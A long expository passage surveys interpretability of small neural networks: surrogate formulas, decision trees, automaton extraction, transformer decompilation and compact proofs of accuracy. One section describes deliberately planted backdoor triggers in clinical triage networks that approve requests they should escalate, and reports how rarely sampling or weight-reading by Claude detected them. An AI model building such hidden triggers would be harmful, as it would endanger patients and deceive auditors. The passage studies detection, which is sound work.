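This is good evidence that people can write an accurate formula for a fairly smooth function of 20 inputs without using the weights. R² and the strength ratio depend only on outputs, so they provide no evidence about descriptions of the network's internal steps.

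Another experiment used a network trained on records that understated deaths among women farmers over 65. With the calculator, Astra identified this subgroup in all six runs, again with or without the weights. Astra did worst at repairing the network, which does require the weights. In one version, it had to raise the subgroup's log-odds by 1.6 without changing those of other patients. Even with the calculator, it raised the subgroup's log-odds by about 1.5 but also shifted the other patients' log-odds by 0.2 on average, slightly worse than a short script did.

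Astra also listed relationships that nobody had planted. For each null network it reported three to eight, mostly changes of 0.3 to 0.5 in the log-odds across the range of one laboratory value. These were real features of the networks, learned from noise in the training data. Networks trained with the threshold on l₃ also contained negative interactions between l₃ and other laboratory values. The same interactions appeared in three networks trained on resamples of the same cohort, although the formula that generated the deaths had none. γ was faithful to T, but T was inaccurate about W, so a doctor who took the formula as a finding about patients would be misled.

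### Recognising a network without reading it

A language model might also describe a network correctly because it recognises the network. *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (Ahmed, 2026) tested this with image classifiers of about 125,000 parameters. Claude Opus 5.5, a language model from Anthropic, received the weights as plain text, with no tools and no way to run the network. The prompt did not name the dataset or the classes. The model's task was to name the dataset or, in a revised version, to describe the images and say what each output stood for.

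Claude correctly identified CIFAR-10, a popular collection of small photographs in ten classes, as the training data for two networks, with 90% and 92% confidence. It had real evidence, because the output weights form two groups that match the four vehicles and six animals in the dataset's usual order. Ahmed then renumbered one network's outputs so that the vehicles were at positions 2, 4, 5 and 7. Claude found the group at its new positions but still claimed that the standard order fitted. It misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted, including automobile and truck, which it took for deer and horse.

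Less familiar datasets caused similar errors. Claude attributed all three networks trained on photographs of fast food to CIFAR-10. It described a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy as a classifier of animal photographs, and interpreted the output for trees as "frog". Yet some of Claude's arithmetic was impressive. It correctly inferred from running averages stored in barely trained networks that training had stopped after about three steps.

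Ahmed concludes that Claude combined local calculations with prior knowledge of famous datasets. That seems plausible, but Ahmed ran most conditions only once and did not test whether Claude could calculate even one output from the weights. Working through 125,000 weights by hand in one reply may be too much for any reader.

Liu and Yang got a more encouraging result on two networks of only 105 weights. They reordered the hidden units and flipped the signs of half of them, which changes the list of weights but not the function. Astra identified the same relationships as before, with nearly the same strengths. But their prompts named every input, while Ahmed's didn't explain what the outputs meant.

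### Decision trees that imitate networks

Researchers extracted rules from networks long before language models could help. Craven and Shavlik's 1996 paper *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that builds a decision tree to imitate a network. TREPAN needs only the network's outputs, so it also works on other kinds of models. Many earlier methods required a particular architecture or made assumptions about the hidden units.

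Ordinary tree-building algorithms have very few training examples for choosing the questions near the bottom of a tree, because each question divides the examples further. TREPAN generates new inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to a question and uses the network to classify them. In the experiments, it used at least 1,000 examples to choose each question. A question can also combine conditions, for instance by testing whether at least two of three hold.

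TREPAN decides where to extend the tree by multiplying the fraction of inputs that reach a node by the fraction of those on which tree and network disagree. A node that receives 40% of inputs with 10% disagreement scores 0.04, so it is extended before a node that receives 5% of inputs with 50% disagreement, which scores 0.025. Craven and Shavlik stopped at 15 questions to keep the trees readable. They defined fidelity as the share of test examples on which tree and network gave the same class.

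| Task | Network accuracy | Tree accuracy | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| Promoters in DNA | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

The trees were more accurate than trees learned directly from the same data, but accuracy doesn't measure fidelity, which is how often a tree gives the same answer as the network. The promoter task is to decide whether a stretch of DNA contains a site where the copying of a gene starts. Tree and network disagreed on 14.3% of the examples. Because there are only two possible answers, exactly one of them was right each time they disagreed. The accuracy figures then imply that the tree was right and the network wrong on about 5.7% of all examples. These examples raise the tree's accuracy even though the tree misdescribes the network on them.

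*A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) calls black-box methods of this type "pedagogical" and contrasts them with "decompositional" methods, which derive rules from the network's internal links. This division is similar to the one between behavioural and explanatory faithfulness. A tree can also be exact, as in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020), which converts a network into a decision tree with the same outputs. But such a tree can be far too large to read.

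### Whether a surrogate is an interpretation

If T is the input-output function, a good surrogate is an interpretation, at least approximately and for inputs like those used to test it. If T is the procedure, a good fit isn't enough. For example, when l₃ is 8, the term max(l₃ − 6, 0) equals 2, but Liu and Yang's scoring doesn't require the network to hold that value anywhere. Astra recovered the threshold from networks with 353 weights and from networks with 38,401, and the formula doesn't capture any differences between their internal steps. In the black-box runs, Astra had no information about those steps.

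A network trained on a simple rule may often compute it in a simple way, in which case the formula would resemble the network's procedure. Checking this requires looking at the network's activations.

Approximation also restricts which statements S one can derive. In the weather example, the absence of population from the formula showed that the forecasts did not depend on it. The same inference fails for a surrogate. Suppose the formula for a null network leaves out l₇ because its effect is small. The network's log-odds might still change by 0.4 across the range of l₇, which would raise a 30% risk of death to 39%.

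Statements with a wide margin are safer. If the formula gives an increase of 2.7 in the risk when l₃ goes from 6 to 9, an error of 0.4 would not overturn the claim that the risk rises. But R² summarises errors over many patients and doesn't limit the error for any one of them.

TREPAN's trees have a similar limitation by design. The algorithm ends a branch once, with 95% confidence, at least 95% of the inputs reaching that branch belong to one class. So a branch that reads "if a and b, then heart disease" may not hold for one in 20 of the inputs that reach it.

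### What a thousand agreements prove

Suppose a surrogate disagrees with its network on a fraction p of inputs. The chance of finding no disagreement in n independent random inputs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For n = 1,000, this chance falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. If there is no disagreement on 1,000 test inputs, we can therefore be 95% confident that the disagreement rate is below 0.3%. For larger samples, this limit is roughly 3/n.

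This is a strong result if the aim is to be right most of the time. It doesn't prove any claim about all inputs, because a single exception would refute such a claim. If the input is a single 32-bit number, a rate of 0.3% allows nearly 13 million exceptions.

A third unit in the absolute-value network shows how easily sampling can miss them:

f(x) = relu(x) + relu(−x) + 1000 × relu(x − 9.99).

For inputs between −10 and 10, this network returns the absolute value except when x is above 9.99, which happens for 0.05% of inputs. A test on 1,000 random inputs misses all of these about 61% of the time, and the absolute value would then look like a perfect surrogate. That surrogate implies that f(10) = f(−10), but f(−10) is 10 and f(10) is 20. Anyone who looks at the weights of this small network will notice the extra unit immediately.

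*Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) describes the same problem in small networks that decide whether a request for a radiotherapy plan needs a physicist's attention. Four of the networks had learned to ignore one of the department's four rules, and Claude Opus 5.5 repaired each by editing 22 to 36 of its 433 parameters. On 190,778 random requests, none of the edits turned a correct decision into a wrong one. By the same calculation, the rate of such errors should be below about 16 in a million. A further 24.7 million requests revealed between 1 and 16 errors per network, or at most 0.65 in a million. These rates were below the limit, but the claim that the edit broke nothing was false for all four networks.

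In a larger experiment, Claude had to decide from the weights whether each network followed the rules for every permitted request. It identified the planted flaw in 16 of 18 flawed networks, but cleared only two of five healthy networks without being forced to answer. One would expect this difference, because clearing a network requires showing that it follows the rules for all permitted requests. But a safety filter also interrupted the audits of healthy networks unusually often, which may explain part of the difference.

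Rare exceptions are especially worrying when someone has planted them deliberately. Nusrat and Nusrat trained three networks to approve requests they should have escalated if the request named a missing structure and the target volume was between 212 and 216 cubic centimetres. At most one in 400 of their random requests meets both conditions, so a sample of 150 would include none of them about 69% of the time. Claude found this trigger in only one of the three networks by reading weights, and in only one, a different network, by choosing up to 150 test requests itself.

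### Agreement on familiar inputs

The 3/n limit also assumes that later inputs come from the same distribution as the sample. Liu and Yang's formulas must fail if inputs move far enough outside the training range. A tanh network's output is bounded because tanh never exceeds 1, but the term 0.9 × max(l₃ − 6, 0) grows without bound and adds 39.6 to the log-odds at l₃ = 50. That failure is expected for a formula fitted between 0 and 10, but smaller changes in the inputs can also make a simplified model's output differ from the original's.

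*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) demonstrated this with small transformers trained on sequences of balanced brackets, with 20 bracket types and nesting up to ten deep. To predict a closing bracket, a network must find the most recent unmatched opening bracket. Transformers do this by attention, which compares a list of numbers for the current position (a query) with one for each earlier position (a key) and takes the most information from the positions whose keys best match the query.

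The team simplified the second layer by keeping only the few directions in which its keys and queries varied most across 1,000 training sequences. With as few as four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on sequences whose bracket patterns had occurred in training. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect but the simplified model often gave different answers, so someone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated the network.

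Another simplification, which directed all attention to the single best-matching position, led to the opposite mistake. The simplified model closely matched the original on both familiar and new patterns, but it was slightly more accurate than the original on sequences nested more deeply than those in training. Someone relying on it would have overestimated how well the original network handles deep nesting.

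Friedman and colleagues suggest that the simplified keys and queries keep coarse information, such as whether the nesting depth is odd or even, and lose finer distinctions that matter mainly on new sequences. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) gives a simple example of such a loss. When a network's activations were reduced to their two main directions of variation, it still identified an easy feature of the input perfectly, but its accuracy on a hard feature stayed at chance until the simplification kept at least four directions.

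The team also trained larger transformers to predict the next character in Java code, and simplified one attention head (a component that performs attention) at a time. The simplified versions agreed with the original less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. The gap was largest when the network had to repeat a name from earlier in the code. For one head, agreement on these names fell from 75% in Java to as low as 61% in an unfamiliar language. But there was no visible gap on Java code that was nested more deeply than the training code, perhaps because real code offers other clues to the right bracket. So testing on different inputs doesn't always reveal a bad simplification, and passing one such test is weak evidence that a simplification will pass another.

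## A recurrent network rewritten as a finite automaton

If a network accepts inputs of any length, nobody can test them all, and even a huge sample leaves out nearly all of them. A proof can cover every input, but only if someone finds a description of the network that a proof can work with. In *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, Van Rossem and Saxe (2025) look for such a description of a small network that tracks whether it has received an odd or even number of ones. They call a network's parameters "a complete but poor representation" and replace them with a finite automaton, a diagram of states and transitions.

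### Networks that read one symbol at a time

A recurrent network processes a sequence one symbol at a time. Between symbols it keeps a list of activations, the hidden vector h. At each step it computes a new hidden vector from the old one and the current symbol x, and then an output y from the new vector:

h_t = f_h(h_{t−1}, x_t) and y_t = f_y(h_t).

The parameters are the same at every step, so the network can handle a sequence of any length.

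In the streaming parity task, the symbols are zeros and ones. The correct output is 1 if the number of ones so far is odd and 0 if it is even. For the string 1101, the correct outputs after each symbol are 1, 0, 0 and 1.

Two ReLU units are enough for this task. If the parity so far is p and the next symbol is x, the new parity is the absolute value of p − x, which a network can compute as before. Let the units hold a and b, with a + b as the parity so far:

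- a_t = relu(a_{t−1} + b_{t−1} − x_t)
- b_t = relu(x_t − a_{t−1} − b_{t−1})
- y_t = a_t + b_t

When the network starts from (0, 0), the string 1101 produces the hidden vectors (0, 1), (0, 0), (0, 0) and (0, 1), which give the right outputs.

### A proof for every length

A deterministic finite automaton has a finite set of states, including an initial state. Each state has an output and, for each input symbol, a transition to the next state. The simplest automaton for parity has two states, Even and Odd, and starts in Even. A 0 leaves the state unchanged, and a 1 switches it. The output is 0 in Even and 1 in Odd.

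| Symbols read | State | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | Even | 0 |
| 1 | Odd | 1 |
| 11 | Even | 0 |
| 110 | Even | 0 |
| 1101 | Odd | 1 |

Let S be the claim that this automaton is right for every string. There are about 1.3 × 10^30 strings of length 100 alone, so no finite number of runs could establish S. But a proof by induction takes only a few lines:

- Before the first symbol, the number of ones is zero, which is even, and the state is Even.
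- Suppose the state is right after n symbols. If the next symbol is 0, neither the number of ones nor the state changes. If it is 1, the number changes from even to odd or from odd to even, and the state switches too. Either way, the state is right after n + 1 symbols.

So the state is correct for strings of every length. The proof has only four cases, one for each combination of the two states and two symbols, because longer strings never lead to a new state.

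This proof is about the automaton, but the same induction works for a network if we can label every hidden vector it can reach as Even or Odd and three conditions hold. The initial vector must be labeled Even, each step must change the label as the automaton's transition does, and the network's output must match the label.

### From hidden vectors to states

Van Rossem and Saxe obtain the labels from the network. Each hidden vector the network reaches is a state, and the initial vector is the initial state. If the symbol 1 takes the network from one vector to another, the automaton has a transition for 1 between those two states. The output of a state is f_y applied to its vector.

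If two strings lead to the same hidden vector, they share a state. This works because the next hidden vector depends only on the current one and the next symbol, so any further symbols will have the same effect after either string. The procedure gives three states for the two-unit network.

| State | Hidden vector | Output | Next state after 0 | Next state after 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (0, 0) | 0 | A | B |
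| B | (0, 1) | 1 | C | A |
| C | (1, 0) | 1 | C | A |

Every transition leads back to a state in the table, so the table describes the network at all lengths.

### A tree that fits the data

Van Rossem and Saxe trained a network with 100 recurrent ReLU units on all strings up to length 10. They extracted an automaton after each pass through the data. At first it had only a few states, with arbitrary outputs. It then grew into a complete tree with a separate state for each of the 2,047 training strings, including the empty string.

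The tree gives the right output for all of them. It also meets the definition of a second description, since it represents what the network does in the language of automata. Yet it is hardly more informative than a table of inputs and outputs. Suppose S is the claim that adding a 0 to the end of a string never changes the output. S follows at once from the two-state automaton. Checking it with the tree takes 1,023 comparisons, and the result doesn't cover strings longer than 10. Induction doesn't help, because no transition in the tree leads back to an earlier state. So the description needs both a language with good rules of inference and a structure that those rules can use.

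Once the network fitted its training data, states began to merge. When enough had merged, all transitions led to existing states and the automaton became finite. At that point the error dropped suddenly for strings of every length tested, up to 10,000 symbols. 103,460 pairs of hidden vectors merged, and in every pair the two strings required the same outputs whatever symbols followed. This is very unlikely to be chance, because about half of all pairs of strings differ in parity.

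Van Rossem and Saxe go further and argue that a finite learned automaton that fits the training data must be right everywhere if the data include all strings up to a length equal to the number of states the task needs. For parity that length is 2. The claim is too strong as stated. A counterexample is the complete tree of depth 10 with every transition out of its last layer returning to the initial state. It is right on all strings up to length 10, but after a 1 followed by ten zeros it outputs 0 instead of 1. Two automata with m and n states are equivalent if they agree on all strings up to length m + n − 2, so the size of the learned automaton matters as well. But we don't need such a guarantee if we have the extracted automaton, because we can check it directly.

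### Why states merge

The loss depends only on outputs for short strings, so it does not explicitly favor merging states. Van Rossem and Saxe explain the merging by continuity, meaning that nearby hidden vectors give similar outputs. Suppose two strings require the same output and the network already gives it for the first. Moving the second string's hidden vector towards the first's then reduces the error.

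They turn this into a simplified model of two nearby hidden vectors. In the model, the squared distance between them at the end of training is

d² = A/2 + √(A²/4 + B²).

B measures how much the required outputs of the two strings differ over all the continuations in the training data. A is the initial squared distance minus a term that grows with the number of continuations and with how strongly the outputs respond to the difference between the vectors. If B is above zero, the square root is larger than the absolute value of A/2, so d² is positive and the vectors stay apart. If B is zero, d² equals A when A is positive and zero otherwise. So the vectors merge only when their strings agree on all outputs and A is zero or negative.

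For a network with small initial weights, the condition on A becomes roughly

C < N · G^(n − m).

N is the number of shared continuations, n is the length of the shortest one, and m is the length of the shorter of the two strings. G is the average factor, below 1, by which one step of the untrained network multiplies the distance between hidden vectors. C is an unknown constant that depends on the architecture.

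If G = 0.1, for example, the right-hand side is 511 × 100 = 51,100 for the strings 01 and 10, which share 511 continuations in the training data, including the empty one. Two strings of length 10 share only the empty continuation, but the right-hand side is 10^10. Longer strings should therefore merge more easily, and in the experiment merging occurred only above a certain length. The condition also implies that merging needs enough data and small enough initial weights. When van Rossem and Saxe varied both, accuracy on strings of length 100 went from chance to 100% at a sharp boundary, although all the networks fitted their training data.

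The model is greatly simplified, since it assumes that the hidden vectors and outputs can move independently and covers only pairs that are already close. It also can't predict where the boundary will be, because C is unknown. But similar results for tanh units and for tasks based on random automata suggest that the effect isn't specific to parity.

### Redundant states

Pairs of short strings often failed to merge even though they required the same outputs, so the final automaton had far more than two states. Hopcroft's algorithm, a standard method from 1971, removes such redundancy. It first groups states by output. The algorithm then splits a group whenever some symbol sends some of its states to one group and the rest elsewhere. When no more splits are possible, each group becomes a single state.

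For the two-unit network, the first step gives the groups {A} and {B, C}. Reading a 0 takes both B and C to C, and reading a 1 takes both to A, so they stay together. This gives the two-state automaton, with A as Even and {B, C} as Odd. The trained network's automaton also reduced to these two states.

Minimising the automaton preserves every output but discards a difference in how the network computes them. In the two-unit network, state B means that an odd-numbered 1 has just arrived, and state C means that at least one 0 has followed it. If the first unit is switched off, the network still outputs 1 after the string 1, because that state uses the second unit, but it wrongly outputs 0 after the string 10. The table of three states and their hidden vectors makes this failure predictable, but the labels Even and Odd do not. The smaller automaton is therefore the better description for claims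 about outputs, and the larger one is better for claims about damage to the network.

### Nearly equal states

Two hidden vectors in a trained network are almost never exactly equal, so Van Rossem and Saxe count them as one state if the distance between them is below 1% of the standard deviation of the hidden vectors. The argument that merged strings lead to the same outputs on any further input then holds only approximately, and small differences between the vectors can grow as the network reads more input.

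A slight change to the two-unit network shows how this can go wrong. Suppose its first unit computes relu(1.0001 × (a + b) − x), and any output above 0.5 is read as a 1. For strings up to length 10, every hidden vector stays within about 0.001 of one of the three original ones, so extraction with a small tolerance would give the same automaton. But each 0 that follows an odd number of ones multiplies the stored value by 1.0001. After a 1 and 4,054 zeros, the value is about 1.5. The next 1 reduces it to just over 0.5, so the output is read as odd even though the string contains two ones. On random strings the errors mostly cancel, so testing would be very unlikely to reveal this failure.

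Extending the induction to such a network would require working with regions of hidden vectors instead of single points. Every vector in the Even region, including those nobody has observed, would have to move to the Odd region on a 1 and stay in the Even region on a 0. Likewise, every vector in the Odd region would have to move to the Even region on a 1 and stay in the Odd region on a 0. Reluplex can check conditions of this kind for a ReLU network, though perhaps slowly. Van Rossem and Saxe give weaker evidence for their trained network, namely the extracted automaton and tests on long strings.

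An automaton is useful as an interpretation because it has few states, and requiring it to match the network exactly would not help much with that. A recurrent network with 100 hidden activations stored at 32 bits each can have at most 2^3200 different hidden vectors, so it is already a finite automaton, but possibly one with about 10^963 states.

### Queries and counterexamples

Researchers have extracted automata from recurrent networks since around 1990. Many early methods divided the space of hidden vectors into regions before extraction began. One cut each unit's range into equal intervals, which gives 2^50 regions for 50 units even with two intervals per unit. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav avoided this in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (2018) by starting with a single region and splitting it only when necessary.

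Their method uses L*, a 1987 algorithm that learns an automaton through two kinds of query. A membership query checks whether the network accepts a particular string, which takes one run of the network. An equivalence query checks whether a proposed automaton agrees with the network on all strings and, if not, returns a counterexample.

On a network that has learned parity, L* needs only five membership queries to find the right automaton. The network labels the empty string, 0 and 11 "even", and 1 and 10 "odd". From these answers L* infers that 0 leads back to the initial state and 1 leads to a new state, where 0 changes nothing and 1 leads back to the initial state. The equivalence query is the hard part, because it concerns infinitely many strings.

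Weiss and colleagues compare the automaton proposed by L* with a second automaton, which approximates the network and whose states are regions of hidden vectors. They trace both automata in parallel, starting from short strings. When the two conflict, they run the network to find out which is wrong. If the proposed automaton is wrong, the string is a counterexample and L* revises the proposal. Otherwise, some region contains vectors that behave differently, and the method splits it. In 36 of 54 experiments with networks trained on random automata, the method recovered the exact automaton used for training. Agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network.

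The counterexamples can be useful even if the extraction fails. One network had learned to recognise simple email addresses, with 100% accuracy on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The method soon found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. Random sampling found no new counterexample in 400 seconds. The method did not produce a small automaton, and a 134-state automaton it proposed did little better than chance on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspect that the network had learned something too complicated for any small automaton.

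### Tasks that need unlimited memory

Finite automata cannot perform some tasks, such as deciding whether every opening parenthesis in a string has a matching closing one. Suppose an automaton with k states could do this for all strings. If it reads k opening parentheses, then counting its starting state, it is in a state k + 1 times. It must therefore be in the same state twice, say after i parentheses and after some larger number j. If i closing parentheses follow, it must give the same verdict in both cases, although only the first string is balanced.

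Weiss and colleagues saw this in practice when they applied their method to networks trained on balanced parentheses. Each proposed automaton was right up to some nesting depth, and each counterexample increased that depth by one. After 400 seconds they had reached depth 8. They also found an unbalanced string that one of the networks accepted, so that network had not learned the rule perfectly either.

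An ordinary finite automaton also needs a finite set of input symbols, but many recurrent networks receive measurements, such as temperatures. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) extends extraction to very large or infinite sets of symbols by using a more general kind of automaton.

### Automata and programs from transformers

Transformers have no hidden vector that passes from one symbol to the next, because attention gives each position access to all earlier ones. In *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, Adriaensen and Maene (2024) adapted Weiss and colleagues' method by treating the activations just before the output as the state. For six simple languages, they recovered the intended automaton in 17 of 18 runs. But the transformers failed on parity. When trained on strings of length 32, they were only about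 46% accurate at the end of strings of length 100.

As Adriaensen and Maene point out, *Automata Extraction from Transformers* (2024) first trains a recurrent network to imitate a transformer and then extracts an automaton from that network. The automaton's states come from the recurrent network, so they needn't correspond to anything in the transformer.

A transformer can also write down its state after each step and read it again. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought*, trained transformers to do this on tasks with 60 states. They could assign 90% of the neurons in one late layer to particular states, and each of these neurons was active mainly when the previous state and the current symbol led to its assigned state. This is evidence about internal steps as well as outputs, but the training data contained the sequence of states,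 so the network did not have to discover them.

For an ordinary transformer, a program may be a more natural second description than an automaton. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) uses a programming language whose operations mirror a transformer's. One operation scores earlier positions, another averages information from them according to the scores, and a third transforms the result at each position. A program in this language can reproduce a network exactly if linear steps can replace the network's normalisation steps without changing its outputs. Huang and colleagues also accept networks whose outputs stay only approximately the same after this replacement, in which case the program is approximate too.

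The full program has the same defect as the complete tree. For a four-layer transformer that finds the most frequent character in a string, the program had 16,201,616 lines. Huang and colleagues then removed whatever had little effect on the output, which left three lines. These compute each character's share of the string and choose the largest.

They count an extraction as successful if the short program gives the same answers as the network on at least 90% of inputs. By this standard, they succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks for which a transformer had generalised to longer inputs, and on nine of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by a rule). They had no success with models that had not generalised. So the ability to extract a short program seems to correlate with generalisation, as van Rossem and Saxe found for finite automata. But a 90% match is too weak to guarantee that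 what is proved about the program also holds for the network.

One of the programs handles brackets nested up to four deep. An automaton for this task would keep the current depth as its state and update it with each bracket. The extracted program instead compares the totals of opening and closing brackets so far. It allows another opening bracket if the difference is below four, and it allows the string to end if the totals are equal. The two procedures accept the same strings, but the transformer appears to use the one that compares totals.

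Another approach is to make extraction easier by restricting the architecture before training. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, built a transformer whose attention heads each copy a single value and whose other components usually take only two inputs. They match each head to a simple pattern, such as "copy the previous value", and fit a formula to the inputs and outputs of each other component. Each formula is a surrogate, but it covers such a small part of the network that there is much less room for hidden steps.

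A readable program can still be wrong. In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) examined transformers that can be converted automatically into Python code. One program, which had to report how often each value occurs in a list, was right on every sampled test, but when given seven copies of the number 4, it output six. The code showed that it had counted to seven correctly but could not output seven, because no training example had required that answer.

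After adding examples with larger counts, Lee and colleagues retrained five networks and ran each on all 335,922 lists of one to seven values drawn from six symbols. None made a mistake. Unlike the induction for parity, however, this test covers only those lists and doesn't show whether the networks would be correct on a list of eight values.

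## A network that finds the largest of four numbers, and the cost of proving it

Testing a network on every permitted input proves how accurate it is, but the number of inputs grows exponentially with their length. With 64 symbols, there are 16.8 million sequences of length 4 and about 10^36 of length 20. An interpretation of the network might allow a much shorter proof. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tested this on small transformers that find the largest of four numbers. They measured how much shorter the proofs could be and how much weaker the resulting accuracy guarantees were.

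### Attend to large numbers and copy them

The input is a sequence of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, such as (20, 5, 19, 3). The network treats each number as a token, one of 64 unrelated symbols, so it has to learn from examples that 20 is larger than 19. It has one layer with a single attention head, no ReLU units, and 32 activations for each position. At the last position it computes a score for each of the 64 possible answers and returns the one with the highest score.

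Gross and colleagues trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of all possible sequences. On average, the trained networks were right on 99.92% of all possible sequences.

In their interpretation, each network's head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to into the output. They found this by studying one network and then checked it on all 151.

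The evidence for the attention step comes from a table with 64 rows and 64 columns, computed from the weights. For each possible final number, it lists how strongly the head attends to each possible number. A table has rank one if every entry is the product of a number for its row and a number for its column, so that 128 numbers determine all 4,096 entries. Singular value decomposition splits any table into a sum of rank-one tables and gives the size of each. Here the largest part has size 7,800 on average and the next only 13, so the attention table is very nearly rank one. In the largest part, the row numbers are almost equal, so the final number hardly affects where the head attends. The column numbers rise steadily with the size of the token.

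Attention weights are proportional to e raised to the power of the attention score. The score rises by about 1.24 from each number to the next, so each number gets about e^1.24, or 3.4, times as much attention as the number just below it.

A second table shows how attending to a number affects the score of each answer. Attending to a number above about 6 raises that number's own score the most, on average by 21.7 more than any other answer's. For smaller numbers copying can fail, but only 2,401 of the 16.8 million sequences consist entirely of numbers from 0 to 6. The order of the sequence hardly matters. When Gross and colleagues removed the part of the attention scores that depends on position, mean accuracy went from 99.92% to 99.93%. The last number also affects the scores directly, bypassing the head, but these effects average only 2.5.

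For the sequence (20, 5, 19, 3), the description implies that the head gives about 77% of its attention to 20, 23% to 19 and almost none to the rest. With the average boost of 21.7, the answer 20 beats 19 by about 12. But for (19, 19, 20, 19), the three copies of 19 together get 47% of the attention, and the margin shrinks to about 1.5. This is less than the typical direct effect of the last number, which the description leaves out. The description therefore gives a clear prediction for most sequences but not for near ties like this one.

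### A guarantee computed from the weights

Gross and colleagues want to prove the statement S that a network's accuracy is at least b, for as large a b as possible. Each proof combines a computation C, which takes the weights and returns a number, with a general argument Q that, for any weights, this number is never higher than the accuracy of the network with those weights. Running C on a particular network gives b, and Q together with a record of the run proves that the network's accuracy is at least b. The record is far longer than Q, so they measure a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in C.

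Q doesn't depend on the interpretation being correct. The interpretation only guides the choice of shortcuts in C. If it is wrong for some network, C returns a low number, but the guarantee is still true. This is an advantage over proofs about an extracted automaton or program, which don't show whether the network does the same thing. A small gap remains because Q treats the weights as exact real numbers, while computers round them. Gross and colleagues leave closing this gap to later work.

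At one extreme, a proof with no computation guarantees an accuracy of at least 0%. At the other, a brute-force proof runs the network on all 16.8 million sequences and counts the correct answers. Here Q is trivial, because the number C returns is the accuracy by definition. The brute-force proof turns the trivial description, a trace for every input, into a proof. It is exact and takes about 2^47 operations, or 140 trillion.

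### What each shortcut saves

The "cubic" proof, whose computation grows with the cube of the number of tokens, uses the fact that attention takes a weighted average. Roughly, if a mixture of smaller numbers could lead the network to a wrong answer, then one of those numbers, repeated, could too. For (3, 17, 40, 9), C only needs to check simpler sequences such as (3, 3, 40, 9) and (17, 17, 40, 9), which contain the largest number, the final number and at most one other. There are fewer than 64³ = 262,144 combinations of these three numbers. Since order hardly matters, C can assume the worst order for each combination instead of trying every order.

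The argument has to treat Q with some care. If it allowed any attention weights, the head might give no weight to the largest number, and the guarantee would be 0%.

The cubic proof needs about 2^25 operations, four million times fewer than brute force, and guarantees 95.3% accuracy. The drop in guaranteed accuracy is partly due to the simplification itself, because one failure on a simple sequence counts against every sequence that depends on it.

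The "sub-cubic" proofs avoid going through all combinations of three numbers. They rely on the attention step of the description, in which a number well below the largest gets so little attention that its exact value hardly matters. C can therefore treat all sufficiently small numbers as a group and assume the most harmful one. But it also counts the network as wrong whenever another number is too close to the largest. In about 23% of sequences, some number is between one and four below the largest, so giving up on all of these would limit the guarantee to at most 77%.

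Knowledge of the network can also improve a guarantee without extra computation. Suppose we need the smallest value of f(x, y) + g(y, z) but have too little compute to try all combinations of x, y and z. Let f be 10 when y is 0 and 0 when y is 1. Let g be 0 when y is 0 and 10 when y is 1, plus or minus 1 in both cases depending on z. The true minimum is 9. Minimising f and g separately gives 0 − 1 = −1, because it uses y = 1 for f and y = 0 for g. If we know that g hardly depends on z, we can add its average over z to f, which gives 10 for both values of y. The variation with z can lower this by at most 1, so we get 9, the true minimum. Gross and colleagues use the same trick in their sub-cubic proof, where it raises the guarantee from 35% to 70% with about the same amount of computation.

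| Proof | What it takes from the interpretation | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | nothing | 2^47 | 99.9% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | separate paths, order hardly matters | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | also that small numbers get little attention | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
| Low-rank attention | also that the attention table is nearly rank one | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |

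The last column measures how much of the network a proof leaves unexplained. It counts the numbers one would still have to look up to describe the network's behaviour fully if the structure assumed in the proof were right. Brute force treats the network as an arbitrary table with 64 scores for each of 64⁴ inputs, or 64⁵ = 2^30 numbers. The cubic proof splits the network into three 64 × 64 tables and two 64 × 4 tables, which hold 12,800 numbers in total. Replacing the attention table with a rank-one table removes almost 4,000 of these.

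The low-rank version takes no less computation than the sub-cubic one, because both still multiply out the matrices for the copying step. The result is a table with 64 rows and columns, but the information passes through only 32 activations, so the table can't copy all 64 numbers perfectly. Gross and colleagues know that the network copies, but they couldn't shorten this part of the proof, and they don't know how the network fits 64 numbers into 32 dimensions without confusing them.

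A guarantee of 70% is far below the network's actual accuracy of 99.9%. Testing 10,000 random sequences would estimate that accuracy to within about 0.06 percentage points, with 95% confidence. But the proofs are certain, and because they bound accuracy separately on different groups of sequences, they can also give guarantees for other input distributions.

The saving is also much larger for longer sequences. For networks that find the largest of 20 numbers, brute force would take about 2^148 operations, which Gross and colleagues estimate is 2^70 times the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model from 2020. The cubic proof guaranteed 88.4% accuracy on average and ran in under two minutes.

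### Small errors in the worst case

If the description were exactly true of the network, a short proof could guarantee the full accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy is lower because of small deviations, such as the attention table being only nearly rank one and the order mattering a little. Researchers often test an interpretation by removing whatever it doesn't explain, or replacing it with an average, and checking that the network still works. A proof has to be stricter, because it must allow for the unexplained parts to take whatever values would do the most harm.

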